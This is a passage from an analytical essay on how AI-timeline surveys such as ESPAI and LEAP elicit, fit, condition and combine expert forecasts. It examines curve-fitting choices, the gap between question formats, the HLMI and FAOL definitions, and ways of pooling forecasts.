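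The columns differ because the curves have different hazards. Under this Weibull curve, the hazard keeps rising, so if the milestone had not arrived after a century, the chance of it arriving in the following year would be higher than ever. The gamma's hazard levels off at about 6% a year. The lognormal's eventually falls, as it would for someone who took a long wait as a sign that the problem was harder than she had thought. These are different views about AI, and her two answers give no reason to prefer one over another. A third answer of 90% by year 50 would be evidence against the lognormal, but would still leave her forecast for year 100 unknown.

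The problem is worse when every answer is low. In the fixed-years half of the 2023 survey, the median answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Weibull, gamma and lognormal curves drawn through the last two points all come within one percentage point of the first, but they reach 50% at about 142, 159 and 229 years respectively. A 50% date attributed to a respondent who gave these answers therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

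At least 15% of respondents asked about FAOL in this format gave it a 0% chance within 50 years. Any curve that stays near zero until year 50 fits their answers with almost no squared error, whether it then rises in the 2080s or the 2800s. The fitting procedure still returns a single curve, and which one it returns can depend on where the search started.

Some published dates depend on extrapolation. Grace and colleagues' FAOL date of 2116 is 93 years after the 2023 survey, and the 2098 date that Portfolio reports for the 2024 round is more than 70 years after that round. In the 2023 round, the last fixed-years question about FAOL was for 50 years out, so for the half of respondents given fixed-years questions, the fitted curves at 2116 were pure extrapolation. Adamczewski saw no dramatic change when he varied the family of curves, which is somewhat reassuring. The HLMI date of 2047 depends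 much less on extrapolation, since it is 24 years from the survey and within the range of the questions.

Grace and colleagues plot a random selection of individual curves to show how widely opinions vary. A reader could mistake one of these curves for the person's own forecast, but it may show near-certainty by a date for which the person gave a probability of 90%.

### A curve that must reach 100%

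Every standard gamma curve approaches 100% as time goes on, so an analyst who uses one assumes the respondent is certain the milestone will arrive eventually. The same is true of Weibull and lognormal curves, and of any average of such curves.

The forecaster with the counters gave "never" a 20% probability, but every gamma curve rises towards 100%. Her fixed-probabilities answers were 4 years for 10%, 24 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. The 2023 procedure enters "never" as 100,000,000 years. Any gamma curve that passes near her first two points is effectively at 100% long before then, so the curve with the least squared error meets those two points and misses the third by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the error. That curve gives a probability of 95% within 100 years and 99.8% within 200, while her own figure is 80% for both.

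This probably explains why Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the exact number entered for "never". For a respondent like this one, entering 1,000,000 years would give the same curve.

Log loss would give a worse fit to her answers. It heavily penalises a curve that has reached 100% at year 100,000,000 when the recorded answer is 90%, so the best gamma curve would still have to be rising then. That curve would miss both of her other answers and put her median thousands of years away.

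Few respondents answered "never". In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey, the mean answer for when the probability would reach 90% was about 457,000 years for HLMI and about 1,010,000 for FAOL. Since each "never" counts as 100,000,000 years, fewer than 1 in 200 respondents can have given that answer about HLMI, and at most about 1 in 100 about FAOL. But more respondents could have had some doubt that the milestones would ever arrive. A respondent who thinks there is a 5% chance that a milestone never arrives can still give a year for 90%. The fixed-years questions don't allow "never" as an answer, so someone who answers 0% for every horizon may mean "never" or "in 80 years".

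An analyst could multiply the gamma curve by a ceiling c below 100%, leaving a probability of 1 − c that AI never arrives. The curve would then have three parameters to fit to three answers, but the fitted ceiling would depend heavily on the choice of a gamma curve. The survey would still need a direct question about "never".

### Letting the forecaster see the curve

Many of these problems persist because ESPAI respondents never see their fitted curves. For example, the respondent who said 90% within 150 years could not correct the fitted curve's figure of 99.98%.

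On Metaculus, by contrast, forecasters shape the distribution themselves. MakeDistribution has a free interactive page where users can try several families of curves, including the interpolated ones that Adamczewski used for his reanalysis. A forecaster who sees that her curve shows near-certainty by year 60 can add another point or choose another family if she doesn't believe it.

Drawing the curve on screen takes longer than typing three numbers, which matters in a survey where each person answers questions about several milestones. The software still limits the available shapes, and a forecaster who has thought carefully about the next 20 years may accept whatever the screen shows for the next 200.

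## Asking for probabilities or asking for years

Large surveys ask people to type a few numbers, so their designers must choose between asking for years and asking for probabilities. In principle the choice makes no difference, because someone with a settled belief would read both answers off the same curve of probability against year.

The same reasoning applies to groups. A person gives a milestone at least a 50% chance of arriving by year 20 if and only if her 50% date is year 20 or earlier. So if a survey assigns people to the two formats at random, the share who give at least a 50% chance by year 20 in one half should be about the same as the share who give a 50% date of year 20 or earlier in the other. An analyst can check this from the raw answers, without fitting any curves.

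### Seventeen years or thirty-four

ESPAI allows this comparison because it assigns the formats at random. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), both halves of the sample read the same HLMI definition and instructions, and only the answer format differed. Grace and colleagues gave each person only one format to minimise confusion.

For the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, the forecast chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years. For the half given fixed years, it reached 50% after 34 years. Counted from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057, while the published combined date is 2047. The 17-year gap between the two halves is larger than the 13-year change in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

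This gap also appears in the median raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so curve fitting did not create it. In the table below, the single figures are those median answers, and the ranges follow from the fact that a cumulative probability cannot fall over time.

| Probability of HLMI | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 40 | By year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% | 10% to 50% | 50% | 50% to 90% | 90% |
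| Fixed years | 0% to 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% | at least 50% |

The two rows contradict each other at year 20. At years 10 and 40, the fixed-years answers are the lowest values consistent with the other row. The median fixed-years answers take twice as long to reach both 10% (10 years against 5) and 50% (40 years against 20). The mean fixed-years answers were 35% for year 20 and 55% for year 40, and a straight line between them crosses 50% at about year 35, close to the published 34.

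Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format also produced later predictions in 2016 and 2022. For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives only the combined date of 2042.

Other milestones show the same effect, and Adamczewski gives the example of retail salesperson. In the fixed-years half, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do this job within 20 years. In the fixed-probabilities half, only about 15% of respondents put their 50% date that late. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance within 50 years, while the great majority of the fixed-probabilities half put their 90% date much sooner.

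### What could cause the gap

Adamczewski's tables also include the answers at the 15th and 85th percentiles, so the comparison can go beyond the middle of each group. In the next table, about 15% of each half expect the milestone sooner than the "early" respondent, and about 15% expect it later than the "late" respondent. The table includes every case in which both formats give a year for the same probability.

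| Milestone | Respondents | Probability | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Early | 50% | 7 years | 10 years |
| HLMI | Median | 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| HLMI | Median | 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| HLMI | Late | 10% | 20 years | 40 years |
| FAOL | Early | 10% | 10 years | 10 years |
| FAOL | Median | 10% | 40 years | 50 years |

These are round numbers, so small differences between them mean little. They are still enough to test several explanations.

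Respondents might treat the years in a question as a hint about when the milestone is likely. For a milestone they think is close, the hint should make their answers later, which fits the retail result. For a distant milestone it should make their answers earlier, but this did not happen with FAOL. The median fixed-years respondent gave FAOL only a 10% chance within 50 years, while the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave it a 10% chance within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70. Anchoring on the offered years may add to the gap for near milestones, but it cannot be the whole cause.

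A related idea is that people spread their probability too evenly over the options they see. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described this bias in 2005 and found it even among experts in decision analysis. The HLMI horizons divide the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later. An even spread would give cumulative answers of 25%, 50% and 75%. The fixed-probabilities half is already close to that, since a gamma curve through their first two median answers gives about 24%, 50% and 81% at the same horizons. A pull towards an even spread would hardly change those figures, and would not lower them to the fixed-years half's 10%, 30% and 50%. If this bias affects the fixed-years half, it has probably raised their answers and narrowed the gap between the two halves.

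The people asked to name years could instead be the ones who err. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman showed in 2004 that people usually state too narrow a range for an unknown quantity, and that how much too narrow depends on how the question is asked. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson argued in 2007 that people treat the few cases that come to mind as if they covered all the possibilities. On their account, this causes more error when people produce a range themselves than when they judge the probability of a range they are given.

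Naming the 10% and 90% dates is a task of the first kind. If the resulting ranges are too narrow, the 10% date should be too late and the 90% date too early. The FAOL answers partly fit this pattern. Early respondents in both halves put the chance at 10% after 10 years, but the fixed-probabilities answers then rise faster, to 50% within 20 years and 90% within 35, while the fixed-years answers reach only 30% within 20 years and 60% within 50. For HLMI, however, the median respondent's 10% date is earlier under fixed probabilities (5 years, compared with 10 under fixed years), whereas narrow ranges would have made it later.

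Rounding is a weaker explanation for the gap. Rounding 5% down to 0% makes a milestone look more distant, but rounding 95% up to 100% makes it look closer. More than a quarter of the fixed-years respondents gave a 100% chance that machines could do retail sales work within 50 years, so rounding there should have reduced the gap. Some people also type 50% when they have no idea, which could explain the median of 50% for HLMI at year 40. At year 20, though, the fixed-probabilities half had already reached 50%, so fixed-years respondents who defaulted to 50% would have narrowed the gap.

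Respondents may also start from the present and stop adjusting too soon, which would push answers in both formats in the observed directions, for near and distant milestones alike. A respondent asked for a year might start with today and count forward until a 50% chance no longer seems absurd. One asked for a probability might start at 0%, since the machine doesn't exist yet, and move up until the number seems high enough. Stopping early would make the year too soon and the probability too low.

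This conjecture does not fit every row of the table. It predicts a gap at 10% among early FAOL respondents, but the table shows none. Adding a second bias, toward narrow ranges, would improve the fit because it pushes the 10% date in the opposite direction. But two adjustable biases can fit six round numbers even if neither is real.

An experiment that varied the horizons would separate some of these explanations. Suppose half of the fixed-years respondents saw 5, 10 and 20 years and the other half saw 20, 50 and 100. Both groups would give a probability for year 20, and their answers should match if their beliefs are settled. People who spread probability evenly across the intervals would tend towards 75% for that year in the first group and 25% in the second. People who start from 0% and adjust upwards too little would give low answers in both groups.

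### A survey that found no difference

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats on a different question. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from a point of view of its own. These were the median answers:

| | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
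|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 |
| US public | 5% in 2024, 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the 50% dates. They found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.882).

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. No fixed-years question asked about any date between 2034 and 2100, so the researchers' answers of 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100 fit a 50% date almost anywhere in those 66 years. The fixed-probabilities half gave 2050, which was 26 years away, but a curve through the fixed-years answers could just as easily reach 50% in 2076, twice as far away. Where each fixed-years respondent's 50% date fell within that interval therefore depended heavily on the fitted curve.

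The raw answers do conflict at the top of the range, in the same direction as in ESPAI. Researchers gave 90% by 2100 when asked with fixed probabilities and 70% when asked with fixed years. In the public sample, the half given fixed probabilities reached 90% by 2075, while the half given fixed years reached only 60% by 2100.

Dreksler and colleagues note that the fixed-probabilities format did not let people answer "never", which may have made its dates earlier and less reliable. A separate question asked how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, and the public's median answer was 25%. If someone puts the chance of "never" above 10%, there is no year by which they can consistently think AI is 90% likely to have subjective experience. If the fixed-probabilities half resembled the rest of the sample, at least half of the public respondents in that format had to name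 such a year even though their beliefs implied there wasn't one.

Doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive cannot explain the whole gap between the formats in ESPAI in the same way. The formats differ even on when HLMI reaches a 10% chance of having arrived, with one giving 5 years and the other 10. A respondent would have no such date only if they thought the chance of HLMI never arriving was above 90%.

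### Percentages and "1 in X"

Question format had a much larger effect on forecasts of human extinction. In a study reported in 2023 by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, lay people who answered in percent gave a median probability of 5% for extinction by 2100. Those who filled in the X in "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

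In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace explains that the "1 in X" respondents, unlike the other group, also saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The examples may have caused most of the difference in answers by showing people how small a probability can be. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if it is widespread, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

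She also doubts that it matters much for ESPAI's own questions about extinction. A researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would probably type 0 or 1 rather than 5. If people generally lowered their estimates after seeing examples of rare events, those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines should give lower probabilities of disaster, but in the survey they gave similar or slightly higher ones.

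Most of the probabilities that determine an arrival date are too large for this effect. Answers of "30%" and "3 in 10" don't differ nearly as much. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities half give years, not probabilities, so a different probability scale could not change their answers.

The exception is a milestone that people consider remote. For FAOL, the median fixed-years answers were 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50, and the Weibull curve through them does not reach 50% until about year 142. Suppose a respondent typed 2% because it looked like a very small number, when she believed something closer to 1 in 10,000. If her 10% for year 50 stands, the curve rises more steeply and passes 50% after only about 64 years, so correcting a small probability downwards brings the forecast date forward by almost eight decades. If she also overstated the 10%, the date could move back again. The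 "1 in X" result does not estimate either error, but it is a reason to distrust any 50% date extrapolated from answers of a few percent.

### Whether to merge the formats

Grace and colleagues publish combined curves that include both formats. In the FAQ, Grace says that using several framings is a way to mitigate the inconsistency of experts' answers. Grace and colleagues also count that inconsistency as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They write that if a seemingly unimportant change to a question changes the answers a lot, even the combined answers to any particular question may be a poor guide.

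The case for merging is clearest if respondents have a settled belief that each format distorts. Let B be the 50% date of that belief, in years from the survey. The two formats gave HLMI dates of 17 and 34 years, and the combined date was 24 years. The combined date is the closest of the three to B if B is between 20.5 and 29 years. Outside that range, one of the formats is closer, but nobody knows which, and the combined date is never the furthest from B. If people stop too soon in both formats, B is between 17 and 34 years, and the combined date is the closest over half of that interval.

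Adamczewski merges the formats in his own analysis. He thinks the separate results should be available too, but that a survey has to aggregate its answers to produce anything useful, and that science always involves combining things that are alike in some ways and different in others.

The objection is that B may not exist, a possibility Adamczewski himself raises in a footnote. He writes that where answers depend this much on the question, purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". Fewer than 8% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many of the others may have made up their answers on the spot, using whatever the question gave them. In that case the combined date reflects AI Impacts' decision to put half of the sample in each format. If the survey had put three-quarters of the respondents in the fixed-years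 format, the combined date would have been later than 2047, even though no researcher's views had changed.

Merging also makes experts appear to disagree more than they do. As Adamczewski points out, the range of individual curves is wide partly because the answers are sensitive to the framing. Two researchers with identical views could appear on the same chart with 50% dates 20 years apart because one was asked for years and the other for probabilities.

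Each ESPAI respondent answers in only one format, so the survey cannot show whether respondents have a settled belief. A survey could ask the same people in both formats, point out any contradiction and let them revise their answers. If the revised answers no longer depended on which format came first, that would be evidence of a settled belief that merging the two formats can estimate. If people kept whichever answer they gave last, the average would not correspond to any settled belief. Such a survey would take longer and risk the confusion that AI Impacts wanted to avoid.

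ESPAI cannot show which format is more accurate for HLMI until HLMI arrives. In 2008 Ali Abbas and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment and found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the values and asking for probabilities. That favours the fixed-years format, which gives the later date. But a slight advantage in one experiment is little help in choosing between 17 and 34 years for a technology that nobody has seen. Grace and colleagues publish a combined date instead of choosing one.

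They did rely on one format to test whether forecasts had really moved between 2022 and 2023. They compared only the fixed-probabilities respondents from each round and found a significant shift towards earlier dates for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052). They also note that the later of the two HLMI results for 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. A format that distorts answers by the same amount each time can still show which way opinion is moving, even though the date it gives is wrong.

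## What event the reported probability is about

In ESPAI, respondents who name years and those who name probabilities read the same definition of HLMI, but their dates are 17 years apart. Changing the event in the question, or attaching a condition to it, can move the date by much more than that.

### All tasks and all occupations

ESPAI's own pair of milestones shows how much the event matters. These are the years in which the combined curves reached 50% in each round:

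| Survey round | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Forecasts have always put FAOL later than HLMI, and between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date moved a year earlier for HLMI and 28 years later for FAOL. The definitions suggest that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. A consistent person would therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for any year. Grace and colleagues reason similarly that reaching HLMI either implies FAOL or suggests that it is close.

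The survey asks each researcher about only one of the two milestones, chosen at random, so this can happen without any researcher being inconsistent. But random assignment also means that the two groups should hold similar beliefs.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts already appears in the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so extrapolating curves did not create it. In the fixed-years framing, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. About 85% of FAOL respondents gave a probability below 30%.

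### What else differs between the two questions

The HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, so its forecasts are conditional on that. The FAOL question has no such instruction, so someone who expects a war or a collapse to set science back would have reason to give FAOL a lower probability.

For this to explain the gap, researchers would have to see about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science within a decade. That rough estimate assumes that the two milestones are the same event, that everyone gives the same probability c to science continuing undisrupted, and that any disruption rules the milestone out. The FAOL probability is then c times the HLMI probability. The mean answers for 10 years ahead were 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL, so c would be 0.33. If disruption only delayed the milestone, the chance of disruption would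 have to be even higher. It is hard to believe that researchers are this pessimistic, and many of them probably didn't read the instruction closely enough for it to matter.

The two groups also answer different questions beforehand. FAOL respondents first give dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. HLMI respondents first consider four tasks from a list of 39, most of them much narrower than a job. Respondents expected machines to take longer to match surgeons and AI researchers than to do any of the listed tasks. If people use the examples they have just seen to picture "all occupations" or "all tasks", the FAOL group pictures something harder. Since HLMI respondents saw different sets of tasks, an analyst could use the existing data to check whether those who considered harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

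Grace and colleagues add two possibilities from their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also take FAOL to mean that employers have adopted the machines, contrary to its definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake when summarising the survey, describing the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists can misread the question this way, a respondent who spends a minute or two on it can too.

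Nobody has established how much each of these differences contributes. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 round were still unsure of the cause, though they thought the definitions and the way of asking might each play a part. An experiment could separate some of the causes by giving a random half of each group the no-disruption instruction, and by asking the questions on single occupations after FAOL for a random half of the people who get them.

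### One date or two

Adamczewski proposes merging the two milestones. He pools the answers to both questions, resamples the FAOL answers so that each milestone has equal weight, and takes the median across people. The merged curve reaches 20% probability in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

He argues that the definitions are close enough to count as two framings of one question. He also thinks that readers will remember only one date whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets people choose the one that suits them. To see which date they choose, he looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

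Finally, he points out that Grace and colleagues keep HLMI and FAOL separate but merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though those disagree too. He writes that anyone who objects to merging different framings should also separate these two formats.

This argument is weaker than it looks because the two format groups forecast the same event, while the HLMI and FAOL groups read different definitions. Only one of those definitions came with the condition that science continues without disruption. A merged date of 2073 combines forecasts made with and without that condition, so it is hard to say what would have to happen by 2073 for the forecast to be correct.

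The merged date also depends on giving the two questions equal weight. In 2023, more than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, and counting every answer once would give an earlier date. Adamczewski also finds that many respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near 0%, while many others put it near 100%, so a small change in the weights can move the median a long way.

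Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in merging, and he would prefer summaries to give the 20% and 80% dates rather than only the median. His count of citations is still a good argument against reporting the HLMI date alone. A simpler remedy is to print both dates, as Portfolio did with 2042 and 2098.

### Dates that assume arrival before 2100

The condition in ESPAI's HLMI question is easy to miss because it is in the instructions. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a condition that changes how the answer is calculated.

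Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this will happen if it does happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same article describes AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and mentions no cost limit.)

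The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel will agree before 2100. Given that it does, the experts' 25%, 50% and 75% dates were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute's heading for these results leaves out the condition and refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

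Suppose that one expert holds all four of the expert numbers. Anything that happens by 2050 also happens before 2100, so her unconditional probability for a year t before 2100 is

P(T ≤ t) = P(T < 2100) × P(T ≤ t | T < 2100).

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

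She puts the probability that the panel will have agreed by 2050 below 50%. Her unconditional median is the year the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That year must lie between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation puts it in 2057 or 2058. Her unconditional probability does not reach 90% before 2100.

The more an expert doubts the condition, the larger the correction. An expert with the same conditional dates who gave agreement before 2100 a 60% chance would reach an overall probability of 50% only when the middle column reached 83%, so his median would fall after 2065. An expert who gave it a 40% chance would have no median before 2100, but could still report 2050 as the conditional date.

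### Why the panel's medians cannot be multiplied

It is tempting to apply the same multiplication to the panel and announce that LEAP's experts see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the 80% and the 2050 are summaries of many people's answers, and the median of a product is generally not the product of the medians. Three experts are enough to show this:

| | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, given agreement before 2100 | By 2050, without the condition |
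|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Expert B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 18% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median unconditional probability is 18%. These differ because each median in the bottom row comes from a different expert: the 80% from B, the 50% from C and the 18% from A.

With medians of 80% and 50%, the median of the products can be anything from almost zero to 50%. It cannot exceed 50% because at least half of the panel gives 50% or less in the middle column, and multiplying by another probability cannot raise that number. It can be close to zero if the experts who are confident of arrival before 2100 mostly expect it late in the century, while those who think it would come soon if it came at all mostly doubt that it will come.

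Means come closer in this example, where the mean of the products is 35% and the product of the means is 36%. In general the two differ by the covariance, which measures how much the answers to the two questions tend to rise and fall together. They are equal if the answers are uncorrelated.

The institute's article attributes the 80% to the median expert and calls 2050 a median forecast, but does not explain how it combined the experts' dates. Each date could be the median of the years that individual experts gave for that probability. Or the dates could come from one curve that pools the experts' forecasts, and the 26 years between 2039 and 2065 would then include disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. The difference could be large, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation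 in their forecasts across the questions in its first three waves.

To find the panel's unconditional median for 2050, an analyst would need each expert's two answers, not just the published medians. The analyst would multiply each expert's answers together, then take the median of the products.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

The AI Futures Project attaches a different kind of condition to its dates. In 2026 it announced that its forecasts would now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it. Before then, its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but its members had given these little thought, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

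Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that an "automated coder" will exist by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

An automated coder may still arrive by 2030 even if a government slows AI down, so a reader needs two more numbers to make these figures unconditional, the chance of a slowdown and the chance of arrival despite one. The LEAP dates can be converted with a single multiplication. If LEAP's condition fails, AGI has not arrived before 2100, at least in the panel's judgement, so that possibility adds nothing to the probability for 2050.

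Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's numbers and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown. If a slowdown would rule out an automated coder by 2030, the reader's probability of arrival by that date is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. If a slowdown would make no difference that soon, it is 60%. The same reasoning gives a range of 56% to 80% for 2035. Her median is therefore before 2035, but her probability of arrival by 2030 could be above or below 50%.

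Even this assumes that slowdowns are unrelated to how fast AI would otherwise have advanced. If governments step in mainly when AI is advancing quickly, the futures in which nobody steps in will disproportionately be ones where AI advances slowly. The conditions "if nobody were to slow AI down" and "given that nobody does" could then lead to different forecast dates. The AI Futures Project's wording is closer to the first.

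### When the answer is a share of votes

The event in LEAP's AGI question is a vote, which headlines also tend to omit. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2050. LEAP planned its monthly surveys only until 2028, so someone would have to assemble a panel for a later vote.

Unlike the AGI question, one question in LEAP's first survey, in 2025, did not ask for a probability. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. On average, respondents predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", but the institute first reported this as a 23% chance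 that the world would be closest to that scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the mistake. In December 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She gives "rapid" a 90% chance of winning the vote if progress has been rapid and a 20% chance if it hasn't. Her probability that "rapid" wins is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

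The share of votes is another quantity. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it is not. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards reporting the mean, so her best answer is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 members. That is 37% of the panel, slightly above the 35% given in the post. With the same belief about AI, she could correctly answer 23%, 36% or 37%, depending on which question she thought she was answering.

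Working backwards is harder. If h is the share of votes she expects for "rapid" after rapid progress, and l the share she expects otherwise, her answer s implies a probability of rapid progress of (s − l)/(h − l). The same answer of 23% is consistent with very different beliefs:

| Expected share for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share otherwise | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
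|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 40% | 5% | 51% |

The original report was correct only for someone who expects a unanimous and accurate panel.

Nobody can apply even this formula to the real answers with confidence, because many respondents probably misread the question. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread it. titotal points out that the institute's own report mixed up the same quantities, so respondents could hardly be expected to keep them apart.

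Bouchard also objected that the report had left out the words "best matching". Panelists must choose one of the three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" means only that events were closer to that description than to the other two. A panelist could choose it even if AI had written no prize-worthy novels. A panelist who had seen almost no progress would have to choose "slow", a scenario in which household robots can load a dishwasher. The institute quickly accepted this point.

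It defended the question itself, saying that the answers can be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and then nobody could say whose probabilities had been better, whereas a count of votes gives an agreed result. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that asking about the panel keeps an individual's stubbornness from affecting the answer. Even if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say is still useful. Karger also said that the report had five main findings, each resting on several pieces of evidence, and that the mistake had no large effect on them.

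titotal grants the last point, and agrees that a panel should answer some questions that can be scored. But one number cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think that the panel votes at random. The need for a score is a reason to ask about votes, but gives no licence to report the answer as a belief about AI.

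The institute corrected the report in three places. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The number is unchanged, but the report no longer presents it as a probability.

The outcomes of some forecasts can be decided without a vote. In its 2026 survey, LEAP also asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest task a model could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. Forecasts like this are quick to score, but they cover a much narrower event than rapid progress or AGI.

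For broad events, titotal suggests asking experts how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would choose it if progress really were rapid. In 2030, the institute could score the answers about the panel, and it would have the experts' own probabilities of rapid progress without inferring them from a vote.

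## Combining many forecasts into one

Anna is sure that a milestone in AI will arrive between the start of 2030 and the start of 2040, and she finds every moment in that decade equally likely. Ben is just as sure that it will arrive between the start of 2060 and the start of 2100, and he has no favourite moment either. An analyst who wants one forecast from the two of them gets very different answers depending on the combining rule:

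| | Chance by 2040 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Ben | 0% | 2064 | 2080 | 2096 |
| Probability averaging | 50% | 2032 | any date from 2040 to 2060 | 2092 |
| Year averaging | 0% | 2047.5 | 2057.5 | 2067.5 |

Few real forecasters are this certain, but the disagreement is realistic: ESPAI respondents were split in much the same way over FAOL by 2100.

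### Averaging probabilities

For n people with cumulative curves F₁ to Fₙ, the rule is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

For 2035, Anna's 50% and Ben's 0% average to 25%. By 2040, Anna's curve has reached 100% and Ben's is still at 0%, so the combined curve is at 50%, where it stays until 2060. The combined curve passes 10% in 2032, when Anna's passes 20%, and 90% in 2092, when Ben's passes 80%.

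Statisticians call this rule the linear opinion pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes it as the usual choice. It is exactly right for an analyst who thinks that either Anna's or Ben's forecast is correct but has no idea which. The analyst's probability of arrival by any given year is then the average of Anna's and Ben's.

The median in this example is very sensitive to the weights. Every date from 2040 to 2060 splits the combined probability in half, and an analyst who takes the first year at 50% would publish 2040. The median would fall in late 2039 if she gave Anna 51% of the weight and in late 2060 if she gave Ben 51%, so a two-point change in the weights can move it by 21 years.

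### Averaging years

Year averaging applies the same formula to quantiles:

Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n,

where Qᵢ(p) is the year in which person i reaches probability p. Anna reaches p at 2030 + 10p and Ben at 2060 + 40p, so the combined forecast reaches it at 2045 + 25p. That is an even spread from 2045 to 2070.

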